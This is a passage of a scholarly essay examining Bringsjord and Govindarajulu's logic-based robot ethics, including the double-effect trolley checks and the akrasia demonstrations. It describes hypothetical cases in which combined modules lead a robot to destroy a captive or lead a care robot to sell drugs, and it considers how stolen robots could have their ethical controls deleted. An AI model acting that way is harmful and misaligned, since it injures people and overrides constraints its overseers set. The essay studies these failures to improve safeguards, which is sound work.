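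Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's press release *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), issued two weeks before the conference, gives the reason for the slower layers. Bringsjord argues there that no finite set of rules written in advance can anticipate everything that happens in war, so a robot must be able to reason on the spot. In his example, a robot medic carrying urgently needed medicine comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot has to decide whether to stop and, if it does, whether it may cause the Marine extreme pain by applying traction that could save his life.

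Bringsjord's argument applies to the filter as well. In the Tufts HRI Lab's description of the joint project, the first layer simply flags ethically charged situations. Anything it fails to flag never reaches the theorem prover, so the stack can't notice moral problems any better than its shallowest layer does. The published account of Sequence 2 credits the framework as a whole, without naming the layer that stopped Robert.

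According to the RAIR Lab's web page, a robot needs to be able to detect akrasia and reason about what would have happened otherwise to conclude that it must not hurt its prisoner. It can then conclude that hurting the prisoner would have been akratic.

The material conditional doesn't work here, because it also makes "if I hurt the prisoner, I win a medal" true of any robot that leaves the prisoner alone. For the check to be useful, the program has to suppose that the robot commits the act and work out what would follow. In Sequence 2, Robert intends to keep holding the sparkbot. Adding "Robert hurts the sparkbot" to the facts doesn't remove that intention, but D5 requires it to be absent. So the program has to drop the intention as well, and someone has to decide which other facts it should keep.

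The 2014 paper reserves conditionals of this kind for the fourth layer, but the RAIR Lab's page attributes the reasoning to DCEC\* itself. The page lists ShadowProver as the prover for the akrasia demonstration, presents the result as a video, and refers readers to the lab's papers for details.

Even if the reasoning works, avoiding akrasia is an odd reason for leaving a prisoner alone. To show that hurting the sparkbot would be akratic, Robert must already have shown that it believes it ought not to do so. A filter that blocked forbidden acts would be enough, and it would also catch harms that involve no desire and therefore no akrasia, such as Robert crushing the sparkbot by gripping it too hard. Akrasia seems more useful as a diagnosis after something has gone wrong, since it can point an engineer to a desire that the robot's duties failed to control.

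### Two harmless modules

Bringsjord and colleagues also explain how careless engineering could make a robot behave this way without anyone intending it. Robert starts out as a rescue robot, and its makers give it a self-defence module, selfd, which causes no problems by itself. Later Robert is assigned to manage detainees, and its handlers "cheerfully" install a second module, deta, after a check has "shown" it to be free of problems (the quotation marks around "shown" are in the original). With both modules installed, Robert can commit the akratic act of Sequence 1.

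The slides end just before the formulas of the two modules, so they do not show which lines combine to produce the act. Akrasia requires both a duty and a desire to do something incompatible with it, so it would not arise in a rescue robot with no prisoners to hold, or in a guard with no desire to destroy sparkbots. Presumably selfd supplies the readiness to destroy sparkbots, deta supplies the duty to hold them unharmed, and nothing in either module switches selfd off once a sparkbot is a captive.

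If that is right, the robot has a self-defence rule from before it had prisoners, and "revenge" describes how the result looks from outside. The paper's own phrase is "seemingly vengeful behavior". This should worry an engineer more than a robot with a grudge, because it can happen without anyone doing anything foolish, since a self-defence rule and a rule about prisoners are both reasonable things to install.

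It also makes the repair harder. Robert still has to protect itself from a sparkbot that is loose and charging at it, so removing selfd isn't an option. Somebody has to specify when an attacker becomes a prisoner, and probably also when a struggling prisoner becomes an attacker again.

### A worked example with its formulas

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) gives a second case of modules that are harmless separately and dangerous together, this time with the formulas printed. The case comes from a parable set in 2084, in which a company called Illium Health runs robots that care for dying patients. The robots' lack of empathy is shortening patients' lives and hurting profits, so Illium buys an empathy module called COLT and installs it after a quick approval.

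One of the robots looks after a historian with leukaemia. He has at most three months to live, and his six-year-old daughter will probably become homeless. Among his recordings, the robot finds an old television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT selects this as the right course of action and instructs the robot to do the same.

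The worked example reduces the parable to two modules. COLT makes it a duty to take care of the patient's needs, and a module called GEN gathers information about the world. The robot has its own rules about money and drugs, along with a ban on illegal acts. The contradiction can be followed by hand (∨ means "or"):

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take-care-of-needs | The robot's own facts; also a duty in COLT |
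| 2 | needs-money | GEN |
| 3 | give-money | Lines 1 and 2, by the rule that caring for someone who needs money means giving money |
| 4 | have-money | Line 3, by the rule that giving money requires having it |
| 5 | sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity | Line 4, by the rule that these are the only ways to get money |
| 6 | ¬other-legal-activity | GEN |
| 7 | sell-drug | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | illegal-act | Line 7, by the rule that selling drugs is illegal |
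| 9 | Contradiction | Line 8 and the ban on illegal acts |

The first-order prover SNARK found the inconsistency, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published the code. They compare two ways of checking for contradictions. The first checks each module separately with the robot's facts, and both modules pass. The second checks all the modules together with the robot's facts and its general prohibitions, and finds a contradiction.

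The example is flawed because line 1 is in the wrong place. It lists "take-care-of-needs" as a plain fact about the robot, so line 8 follows from GEN and the robot's own rules without COLT. GEN passes the separate check only because that check omits the robot's general ban. Moving line 1 into COLT fixes this. COLT then lacks lines 2 and 6, and GEN lacks line 1, so neither conflicts with the ban without the other. The general claim is therefore correct, and it is elementary logic, since two sets of formulas can each be consistent while their union is not.

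Line 9 is more awkward, because the chapter uses standard deontic logic for simplicity, and in that logic an act can be forbidden and still happen. Otherwise nobody could break a rule. The simplest way to get a contradiction is to read "forbidden" as "does not happen", and the plain fact in line 1 suggests that the SNARK run did something similar. This reading is sensible for a safety check, which then tests whether the robot can do everything required of it without doing anything forbidden. But it makes akrasia impossible, so Sequence 1 becomes an inconsistent set of formulas and no longer describes a weak-willed robot.

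Checking all the modules together means engineers don't have to test each pair. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a contradiction, so if the whole set is consistent, every smaller combination is too. But the check passes on the day the handlers install COLT, because GEN doesn't learn that the patient needs money until later, on the ward. The check therefore has to run again whenever the robot learns something. That is practical for a handful of simple formulas like these, but in DCEC\* the search for a contradiction may never end.

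Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest two responses to a failed check. If a new module is responsible, the system can reject it. Otherwise the system can isolate a minimal set of premises that produces the contradiction and restore consistency with as few changes as possible, much as some database software repairs conflicting records. The corrected example has eight premises: three facts, four rules and the ban on illegal acts. The contradiction needs all eight, so deleting any one removes it. If repairs are judged only by the number of changes, dropping the ban is as good as dropping the duty to meet the patient's needs or the fact that the patient is poor. A usable version would need somebody to rank the premises.

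The pooled check also requires a logical description of what each module requires, permits, forbids and takes to be true. The paper allows a module to be anything, including a neural network, because first-order logic can in principle represent any computer program. That result is correct but doesn't help much here, because a faithful logical description of a neural network would describe millions of multiplications and would not contain "needs-money". Someone still has to supply the description in terms of patients and money, or build a program that extracts it reliably.

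### Ethics in the operating system

The parable leads to a proposal called the Ethical Substrate Requirement. Every robot operating system must include an ethical substrate, a layer between the robot's sensors and actuators and any higher-level software. The substrate must approve every action the robot plans, whichever module it comes from. Ideally, it would also certify every change to the modules, so that installing deta on a robot that already has selfd would trigger a check of the two together.

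Putting this layer so low down is meant to guard against both problems between modules and sabotage. A company that sells empathy software has neither the expertise nor a business reason to build general ethics into it, so the protection has to come from a lower layer. To illustrate sabotage, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine terrorists stealing a NATO robot whose excellent ethical controls sit above the operating system, then deleting those controls. They compare such controls to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can disable with instructions from the internet.

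The first half of this case is stronger than the second. A layer that sees every action is better placed to catch selfd and deta interfering with each other than a check inside either module. But someone who steals a robot may be able to replace its operating system too. The chapter stipulates that in the better future this kind of tampering is impossible. Putting the controls lower down would make them harder to remove, which is worth something, but the argument doesn't show that it would stop a well-funded group.

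Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their system does not meet the requirement that everything pass through the ethical stack, because DIARC calls the stack only when a situation appears ethically charged. They consider the stack satisfactory for military use in the near term, until somebody gives them access at the right level. At the time of writing, their laboratory had no such access to healthcare or military robots.

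This matters for Sequence 2, where the explanation for Robert's restraint is that the ethical framework was "hooked to the operating-system level". The 2015 chapter describes the same four-layer stack, so whatever the hook was, not every action had to pass through the stack. The group already had the idea of working at the operating-system level, since the RAIR Lab lists a position paper for a September 2013 workshop in Vienna subtitled "Engineer at the Level of the OS!". In their 2019 slides, Bringsjord and Giancola still introduced ethical operating systems under the heading "But We Need …".

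The chapter acknowledges two further gaps. First, the substrate would itself need formal verification, a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires. The chapter describes recent success in verifying an operating-system kernel as encouraging, but predicts that the ethical version will be much harder and notes that very few people have the training. Second, it calls its approach "admittedly deficient" because it makes no provision for emotions. A year earlier, the press release had announced that Mei Si, a Rensselaer specialist in computational models of emotion, would help capture vengefulness in "Vulcan" logic. That work was still under way in 2015.

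### What was stipulated, derived and performed

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| Sparkbots toppled and injured Robert | Stipulated, though the authors mention a short video of a toppling |
| Robert desires to destroy sparkbots | Stipulated as a result of the injury |
| The desire has a strength from 1 to 5 | Stipulated, with no value given for either sequence |
| Revenge is wrong | Stipulated, with a refusal to defend it |
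| Robert has orders to detain and hold sparkbots | Stipulated |
| The thing in Robert's grip is a sparkbot and a prisoner | Stipulated |
| Robert ought not to destroy the prisoner | Derived, according to the story |
| The two modules together produce the akratic act | Derived from the modules' formulas, according to the paper |
| Hurting the prisoner would have been akratic | Derived, according to the RAIR Lab |
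| Capturing, holding and destroying the sparkbot | Performed by real robots, according to the paper |

The stipulated rows contain everything that makes the case morally interesting. The derived rows are still useful, especially the one about the modules, because an engineer could install both modules without noticing the conflict. The desire and the duty each look harmless alone, and a program that combines them does a check that a busy person might skip.

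The last row is the hardest to assess. The paper announces a demonstration in "a pair of real robots", and the earlier press release described one robot that gives in to revenge and another that resists, but the story has only one robot, Robert, who appears in two sequences. The paper doesn't explain how the Nao immobilises a sparkbot, what destroying one consists of, or how a finished proof starts or stops a movement. The last omission matters most. If the prover's output directly controlled the arms, the robots showed that a derivation can govern behavior in real time. If an operator ran the proof first and then started the matching movements, they only illustrated a result the prover had already produced.

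The published descriptions of the two sequences do not give the number of trials, report any failures, or include variants, such as a weaker desire or a sparkbot that breaks free. The same slides give only the definition and the story for Robert. For another Nao demonstration, the rescue of Bert, they list the four axioms given to the prover and the three conclusions it derived, so a reader can rerun the proof.

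According to the Tufts HRI Lab, the project behind the work was due to end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically "amid shifting conditions, conflicting goals, and competing values". The lab's project page lists several dozen papers dated up to 2019, and none has "akrasia" in its title.

Without variants to compare it with, Sequence 2 can't show whether the robot restrained itself for the right reason or would never have attacked. A Nao with deta but without selfd would also have kept holding its prisoner.

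## How an action is checked against the doctrine of double effect

The double-effect demonstration is easier to inspect than Robert's two runs because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published the conditions an action must meet. They state five conditions in English, C1 to C5, and formalize the first four as clauses F1 to F4. An action that satisfies all four clauses counts as permissible. C5, the condition that the agent would rather not face the choice at all, is labeled F5 in the 2017 paper but has no formula there.

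The check takes the background axioms Γ, a formula σ describing the situation, an agent *a*, an action type α, a time *t*, and a horizon H, which is the last moment that counts. It also uses a threshold γ and a utility function μ, which gives each fluent a number at each moment. A fluent is good when its number is positive and bad when it is negative.

Below, Start is the set of fluents the action starts, and End is the set it ends. A good fluent is written f_g and a bad one f_b, and ▷(x, y) stands for "x is a means to y".

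```
F1   Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

F2   Γ ⊢ Σ(y = t+1 to H) [ Σ(f in Start) μ(f, y)
                           − Σ(f in End) μ(f, y) ] > γ

F3a  Γ ⊢ (∃ f_g in Start) I(a, t, holds(f_g, y))
         ∨ (∃ f_b in End) I(a, t, ¬holds(f_b, y))
         for some y after t, up to H

F3b  Γ ⊬ I(a, t, holds(f_b, y))    for every f_b in Start
     Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬holds(f_g, y))   for every f_g in End
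         and for every y after t, up to H

F4   Γ ⊢ ¬▷(holds(f_b, t1), holds(f_g, t2))
         for all t1 and t2 after t, up to H
```

| Clause | What people have to supply | What computes it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | A ranking of actions from forbidden to obligatory | ShadowProver |
| F2 | μ, γ, H and the laws of cause and effect | A simulation in the event calculus, then addition |
| F3a, F3b | The agent's intentions, or duties and beliefs that imply them | ShadowProver |
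| F4 | The facts and laws of the case | A second derivation, after deleting some of the facts |

The verdict as a whole is not a formula of DCEC, so although an engineer can see that an action passes, an agent inside the logic cannot yet know that it passes, or know that another agent knows this.

### Forbidden acts

F1 is meant to exclude acts that are wrong regardless of their consequences. C1 assumes a ranking of actions and requires the action to be neutral or better.

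The printed formula gets this backwards. **O**(…, ¬happens(…)) means "*a* ought not to do α". Putting another ¬ in front negates that obligation, which is the usual way of writing a permission. F1 then requires that this permission cannot be proved. As a result, turning a switch fails F1 if Γ contains a formula permitting the agent to turn it, while a lie passes if Γ is consistent and contains a formula forbidding the lie.

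The slip in the preprint also appears in the conference version, where Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list what a system must reveal before anyone can check it. The item headed "Prohibitions" contains the formula for a permission, ¬**O**(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬φ).

There are two natural repairs. Deleting the extra negation gives "the prover finds no prohibition", which fits the clause's English heading, "not forbidden". Changing ⊬ to ⊢ gives "the prover finds a permission", which fits the requirement that somebody has ranked the action as neutral or better. The two repairs give different results for any action that nobody has ranked.

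Under either repair, the ranking can decide a case before the other clauses matter. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), a rival formalisation, treats pushing as harmless in itself, unlike stealing or lying. Ranking "pushing a person in front of a trolley" as forbidden instead would give the expected verdict without any theory of means or intentions.

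### Adding up good and harm

F2 adds the utilities of everything the action starts, subtracts the utilities of everything it ends, and repeats this for each moment up to the horizon. Ending something bad counts in the action's favour because subtracting a negative utility raises the total.

Turning a switch moves the trolley to another track, and a collision moments later starts someone's death. "Start" therefore has to include an action's indirect effects, which the simulation can find.

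A bigger difficulty is that F2 counts ending a harm as a benefit, but not preventing one. When the bystander acts, the two people on the main track are still alive, so there is no death to end. Read literally, F2 includes the death on the side track but not the two deaths the action prevents. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their simulation both with and without the action, and comparing the two runs would show the prevented deaths. They presumably intended this comparison, but the formula doesn't include it.

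Even on this reading, the result depends on the horizon. Suppose an injection hurts at moment 1 and prevents an illness that would last from moment 5 to moment 10, and that pain and illness each count as −1 per moment. With a horizon of 3, the net utility is −1 and the injection fails the check. With a horizon of 10, it is +5, so the injection passes if γ is below 5.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that increasing H gives stronger versions of the doctrine. This is true for F3b and F4, which must hold at every moment up to H, so a longer horizon can only make them harder to pass. But a longer horizon can make F2 easier to pass, as the injection shows.

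### What the agent intends

C3a requires the agent to intend *only* the good effects. F3a requires it to intend at least one good effect, and leaves F3b to exclude bad intentions. The English text attached to F3a adds in brackets that F2 should still hold after removing all the other good effects, but the formula doesn't include this condition. The condition matters when, for example, a man diverts a trolley to save his parked bicycle, and the diversion also saves two people and kills one. He intends a good effect, he doesn't intend the death, and the total is favourable. The bracketed condition rules out his action because saving the bicycle alone does not outweigh a death.

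Clause F3b makes the doctrine more than a calculation of consequences. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate it with two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other car's action complies. Because the cars have the same utility function and available actions, nobody could tell them apart without access to their intentions.

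Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say a program cannot always work out a system's intentions from its utilities. Winning a million dollars, for example, has high utility for most people, but they don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. The system therefore has to expose its intentions separately. They concede that this rules out checking a complete black box. Such a system could report its intentions in words, but the checker would have to trust that the report was true.

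In the trolley cases, the intention to keep the two people alive comes from the rule that derives intentions from obligations. F3a then succeeds because the prover finds a good intention, and F3b succeeds because it finds no bad one.

### The means test

Neither the event calculus nor DCEC can express that one effect is a means to another, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added the ▷ operator. A harm is a mere side effect if the good effect still comes about after removing the things involved in the harm. Otherwise it is a means. The program can apply this in three steps:

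1. List every name in the harmful fluent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the examples hungry(jack), which yields "jack", and married(jack, sister(mary)), which yields "jack", "sister(mary)" and "mary".
2. Delete every formula in Γ that contains one of those names.
3. Run the derivation again and see whether the good effect survives.

General laws, such as "anyone a trolley hits dies", remain after the deletion because they contain variables and no names. This deletion removes all of the program's information about a person or object, while the one in the definition of akrasia removes a single desire.

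The central part of the printed definition is:

```
Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬holds(g, t2)
```

⊙(*f*) is the list of names in the harmful fluent *f*, and *g* is the good effect. The paper defines ⊗(Γ, θ) as the formulas of Γ that contain no name in θ, so ⊗ already describes the world without the person. Subtracting it from Γ leaves only the formulas that mention the person, which is the reverse of what the surrounding text describes. The published version by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appears to have the same subtraction.

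If the formula is taken literally, the push would pass F4. The remaining formulas would all be about the man on the bridge and would include no laws of motion or collision, so the prover could not derive that anyone on the track dies without him. His death would then not count as a means to saving them. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the push fails F4, so their program presumably used the intended test, ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) ⊢ ¬holds(*g*, *t2*).

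The definition has two smaller flaws. First, it is an implication from "both effects occur" to "the good effect disappears", so a pair of effects that never occur would qualify as means and end. This doesn't affect F4, which covers only effects that occur. Second, the definition specifies only when something is a means, but F4 requires the prover to derive that something is *not* a means. Presumably the program treats failing the test as proof of the negation.

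### Stones, bats and shared objects

In the paper's example of the test, the earlier event is "throwing a stone *s* at a window *w*" and the later one is "*w* getting broken". Without the stone, the window would not break, so the throw is more than a side effect. The paper acknowledges that this intuition fails when the two events share an object. If the earlier event is "hitting a window *w* with a bat *b*", the test removes the window as well as the bat. Then nothing breaks, but only because there is no window. According to the paper, the definition "still works" in this case.

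The stone example has the same problem, though the paper doesn't mention it. "Throwing a stone at a window" also names the window, so the definition removes both objects. In each example, the test gives the right answer for a reason unrelated to stones or bats. It would give the same answer if the action were polishing the window just before somebody else broke it.

The doctrine's medical cases involve a good and a bad effect on one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard case, in which a doctor relieves a dying patient's pain with a large dose of morphine, foreseeing that it will hasten death. Defenders of the doctrine permit this because the death is a side effect. The encyclopedia adds that the medical assumption behind the example is mistaken.

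The injection's harm is dead(patient) and its benefit is comfortable(patient). The test deletes every fact about the patient, so nothing makes comfortable(patient) hold. Programs based on the event calculus commonly treat a fluent as false unless something has started it, so comfortable(patient) becomes false. The death therefore counts as a means, and F4 forbids the injection. For the same reason, F4 forbids an antibiotic that cures a patient but gives them a rash.

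If a programmer instead describes the same benefit as the absence of in-pain(patient), nothing makes in-pain(patient) hold after the deletion, so the absence of pain survives and the death counts as a side effect. The verdict on the doctor therefore depends on whether the programmer wrote "comfortable" or "not in pain". The paper says that similar definitions cover effects that consist in something not holding but does not print them, so this result relies on the natural way to fill them in.

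Removing a person can also give the wrong answer when the two effects have nothing in common. Suppose the man on the side track is a railway worker who unlocked the switch that morning. The bystander turns it, the two people live, and the worker dies. His death contributes nothing to the rescue. But the test deletes every formula with his name in it, including the one recording that he unlocked the switch. Without that formula, the switch stays locked, the trolley runs straight on, and the two people die, so the test classifies the worker's death as a means to saving them.

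The test goes wrong because it removes the man's whole history, while the doctrine concerns his death. A better test would remove only his presence on the track. But that would require deciding which facts belong to the harm, which deletion by name was meant to avoid.

Names also cause a problem when the description of an action includes a person. In the paper's vocabulary, "push" takes the person pushed as one of its terms, while "switch" takes a trolley and two tracks. Deleting every formula that names the man on the bridge therefore also deletes the fact that anyone pushed him. Because the action is deleted along with the person it names, any harm to that person is likely to look like a means.

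### The man's body and the man's death

The switch and the push both pass F1, F3a and F3b, and the push fails only F4. The push passes F3b because the only intention the prover derives is to keep the two people alive. None of the printed rules lets the prover infer that an agent who intends an end also intends the steps towards it, so it doesn't even derive that the agent intends to push. The pass on F3b may seem surprising, because people often describe pushing someone in front of a trolley as intentional killing.

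Adding a rule for steps would not produce an intention to kill, because the agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley but does not need him to die. This is the usual form of the problem of closeness, in which a person can describe what they intend so narrowly that even a certain death falls outside it. Someone who bombs civilians could likewise claim to need them only to *seem* dead until the war is over.

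The verdict therefore depends on F4 alone, and the push fails F4 only because the printed test is crude and deletes the man himself. A test of whether the *death* is a means would leave him on the track and delete only the fact that the collision kills him. The trolley would still stop and the two people would still live, so the death would count as a side effect and the push would pass all four clauses.

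This makes F4 resemble a revision of the doctrine made in response to objections of this kind. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) proposed that the doctrine should rule against choices in which an agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Such choices treat the victim as available for the agent's purposes. On this view, the pusher's intention to use the man as an obstacle is enough to rule out the push. F4 gives the same verdict but does not take the pusher's intentions into account, so it cannot distinguish using a person from merely depending on something they once did, such as unlocking a switch.

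F4 is also stricter than Quinn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that using people in this way needs a larger benefit to justify it but may sometimes be permissible. F4 forbids it whatever the benefit. It would condemn a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, because without him nothing shields the others. The group's 2019 version, by Govindarajulu and colleagues, adds an exception for that case, allowing harm as a means if the agent knows that it falls only on the agent itself. That version also replaces the facts in C1 and C2 with beliefs, so an agent complies if it *believes* that the act is not forbidden and does enough good.

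The reliance on F4 creates a difficulty for the paper's remark about the doctrine of triple effect. Frances Kamm's doctrine permits some acts in which a harm serves as a means, provided the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version "subsumes" it through C4. But C4 forbids using harm as a means, so a program for triple effect would have to drop or weaken it. If the program dropped F4 and kept the other clauses, it would permit the push, because under F3b the agent has no intention to kill. To forbid the push while permitting the cases Kamm wanted to permit, the program would need a richer account of intention than one rule about obligations.

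### Other encodings of "means"

In a 2007 program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, the programmer labels each killing as intentional or not. In the code as Berreby and colleagues reproduce it, the rule for diverting the trolley ends in the label "niKill", for a killing that is not intentional, and the rule for stopping it with a person's body ends in "iKill". Another rule forbids anything labelled "iKill". Berreby and colleagues object, rightly it seems, that the program is given the answer and needs new labels for every new case. By 2016, according to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Pereira and Saptawijaya were using counterfactuals to decide whether a harm is a means.

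Berreby and colleagues instead follow the chain of events. Their program records which events bring about which conditions, and which conditions allow further events. An action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that in turn prevents another bad event or causes a good one. Pushing the man is impermissible because it causes a collision that prevents another one further along. In their version, diverting the trolley directly prevents a collision with five people, and the death on the side track comes at the end of a separate chain of events. Their program has explicit rules for prevention, which F2 as printed lacks.

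They avoid counterfactual tests because such tests go wrong when there is a backup cause, as the akrasia test did when Dana had two reasons to start the episode. The deletion test has the same problem. Suppose two men are standing on a trapdoor above the track, and either man's body is enough to stop a trolley heading for five people. The agent opens the trapdoor. If either man is removed, the other still stops the trolley, so neither death counts as a means. The action saves five people, kills two and passes F4, although it would fail if only one man were on the trapdoor. Tracing the chain of events would handle this case better, because each collision does stop the trolley.

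Their approach has drawbacks too. They treat using something as a means and intending it as the same thing, so they could not distinguish between the two cars that hit a dog. They also avoid the problem of closeness mainly through their choice of vocabulary. In their model, a single event called "crash" both stops the train and kills the person it hits. If they had written "the body blocks the train" and "the person dies" as separate events, the event that saves the five would not be bad, and the push would be permissible.

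Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that neither rival project's logic can safely represent beliefs and intentions, for the reason shown by the knife example. The objection is fair for F3, but it gives their own logic no advantage in F4, where the test compares physical outcomes.

They also sketch a version of "means" for planning programs, which choose a sequence of actions, each with preconditions and effects. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action and a *later* action produces the other effect. The two actions need no connection except their order. If a robot spills water, mops it up (which requires a wet floor) and then delivers a patient's medicine, the spill counts as a means to the delivery. If a single action both requires a harm and produces the benefit, the harm does not count as a means, because the definition requires a later action to produce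 the benefit, yet most people would call this the clearest case of using harm as a means.

### Wishing not to face the choice

If an action has bad effects, C5 requires that the agent prefer a different situation in which it would not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought no earlier rigorous treatment had discussed this condition. They left it out of the 2017 program because it requires computationally hard reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances.

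In a later paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018) split the condition in two. Under C5a, the agent desires to be in a different situation, where at least one available action is not forbidden and has no bad effects. Under C5b, the agent believes that in such a situation it would not perform the action it now has to perform.

C5b needs a conditional stronger than the material conditional. The paper's definition again works by deleting formulas. "If φ were so, ψ would be so" is provable from a set of formulas Γ if some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. It is also provable if φ contradicts itself. The prover derived C5a in under a second and C5b in about eight seconds.

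The definition is too permissive because it accepts *any* consistent part of Γ. Suppose that Γ contains four facts: a match is dry, a dry match lights when struck, nobody has struck this one, and it isn't lit. If we add "somebody strikes it" to the first two facts, we can prove that the match lights, but if we add it to the last fact alone, we can prove that the match stays unlit. Both "if somebody had struck it, it would have lit" and "if somebody had struck it, it would not have lit" are therefore provable. Likewise, a proof that the agent would not act elsewhere doesn't rule out a proof that it would.

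Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the system on 16 small problems and included absurd counterfactuals as a sanity check. In their printed example, the prover should not conclude that if Socrates were not mortal, a contradiction would be true. This check would not reveal the problem with the match, where each conclusion is consistent by itself but the two conflict with each other.

The premises used for C5 also assume much of what the condition is supposed to test. One of them makes it common knowledge that agents should perform only actions that are not forbidden and, outside a dilemma, will choose an action with only good effects. It is therefore hardly surprising that the agent would not choose a harmful action outside a dilemma. The same premise would yield the belief that even the car that likes killing dogs would leave them alone on an ordinary drive. The paper presents its formula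 for the desire as a "mere first formulation" of a complex mental state, with revision expected.

C5 also ends with the words "the action is unavoidable", which the two formal parts don't capture. Traditional statements of the doctrine include a similar condition. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires agents to achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can. Clauses F1 to F4 examine each action without comparing it with the alternatives, so if the bystander had a second switch that sent the trolley onto an empty track, the program would still permit using the switch that kills a man.

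## The two trolley cases and what was run

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested clauses F1 to F4 on a toy railway with two tracks, one trolley and three people, P1, P2 and P3. The positions on each track are numbered, and so are the moments in time. The trolley starts on track 1 at moment 0 and moves forward one position per moment, so if nobody interferes it is at position 23 at moment 23.

P1 is at position 4 on track 1 and P2 is at position 5. Neither can get out of the way in time. In the switch case, P3 is at position 3 on track 2, and the agent can send the trolley from position 3 on track 1 to position 0 on track 2. In the push case there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1. The rest of the story follows from these numbers:

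| Moment | Nobody acts | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Trolley passes position 3 | Trolley moves to track 2 | Trolley hits P3 and stops |
| 4 | Trolley hits P1 | Trolley at position 1 on track 2 | No change |
| 5 | Trolley hits P2 | Trolley at position 2 on track 2 | No change |
| 6 | Trolley runs on | Trolley hits P3 | No change |

The push case needs a rule under which hitting P3 stops the trolley but hitting P1 doesn't. This is physically odd, since a trolley that reaches position 23 has already run over P1 and P2 without slowing down. But if hitting anyone stopped the trolley, it would stop at P1 and P2 would survive. One person would then die whether or not P3 was pushed, and there would be no dilemma. Philosophers usually deal with this by making the man on the bridge very large. The paper just says that the push will damage the trolley and stop it.

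### Adding up the deaths

The utility function gives −1 to a person being dead at a given moment and 0 to everything else. The threshold γ is 0.5.

Both acts should fail F2 as printed, because each causes one death and F2 doesn't count the deaths they prevent. Nothing in the scenario has positive utility, so an act could pass only by bringing a dead person back to life. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the switch complies with the doctrine and that the push differs from the switch only in F4, so both acts must have passed F2. The program must therefore have compared each act with doing nothing.

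The paper doesn't give the horizon for these runs. With a horizon of 10, and counting each death from the moment of the collision, the comparison comes out like this:

| | Moments spent dead, up to moment 10 | Total | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | P1 for 7, P2 for 6 | −13 | – |
| Switch | P3 for 5 | −5 | +8 |
| Push | P3 for 8 | −8 | +5 |

Both gains are well above 0.5. The push scores lower only because P3 dies three moments earlier, which is unrelated to why people object to the push. Counting each death once gives both acts a gain of +1, so both still pass.

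If the program did count moment by moment, the horizon must have been at least 6. With a horizon of 5, P1 and P2 would be dead for a total of three moments without the push, and P3 would be dead for three moments with it, so the push would gain nothing and would fail F2 as well.

Any net saving of one life meets the threshold, which is low for a doctrine that, in the paper's summary, requires benefits to outweigh harm by "a significant amount". Because the calculation counts moments, the switch would pass even with only one person on each track, since the person on track 2 would die two moments later than the person on track 1.

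F3a and F4 need the same repair as F2. F3a requires an intended effect that is either a good condition the action starts or a bad one it ends. Here the agent intends to prevent two deaths, which neither starts a good condition nor ends a bad one. F4 concerns whether a harm is a means to something good, and the only good here is again the absence of a death. The trolley verdicts therefore depend on one of the definitions of "means" that the paper mentions but doesn't print.

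### The one clause that separates the cases

In both cases the harmful fluent is dead(P3), so the means test deletes every formula that names P3 and derives what happens without them. In the switch case, this leaves track 2 empty. The trolley still leaves track 1 at moment 3 and P1 and P2 still survive, so P3's death counts as a side effect. In the push case, the deletion removes both P3 and the push. The trolley continues to positions 4 and 5 and kills P1 and P2, so P3's death counts as a means.

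Only the clause about means distinguishes the two acts, so it is rather surprising that a short summary of the doctrine in the 2019 paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues omits it. The summary lists three conditions: the act is morally neutral, the good outweighs the bad by a large amount, and the agent intends some of the good and none of the bad. A program built from that summary would permit the push. The fuller list later in the same paper includes the clause about means.

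### Four seconds of computing

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report these figures, with times in seconds:

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 | 0.602 |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 | 0.801 |
| Check of F4 | 0.49 | 0.055 |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. Rejecting the push under F4 took about a ninth as long as approving the switch, probably because F4 has to hold for every harmful effect, every good effect and every pair of moments, so a single failure is enough to reject an action.

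Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this a "stopwatch" test in their 2018 paper on counterfactuals. It timed the step from a finished description to a verdict on one named act. The test was worth running because logics with operators for belief and intention have a reputation for being slow, and the 2017 paper calls one standard way of automating them "excruciatingly slow". ShadowProver is fast enough for experiments on cases of this size.

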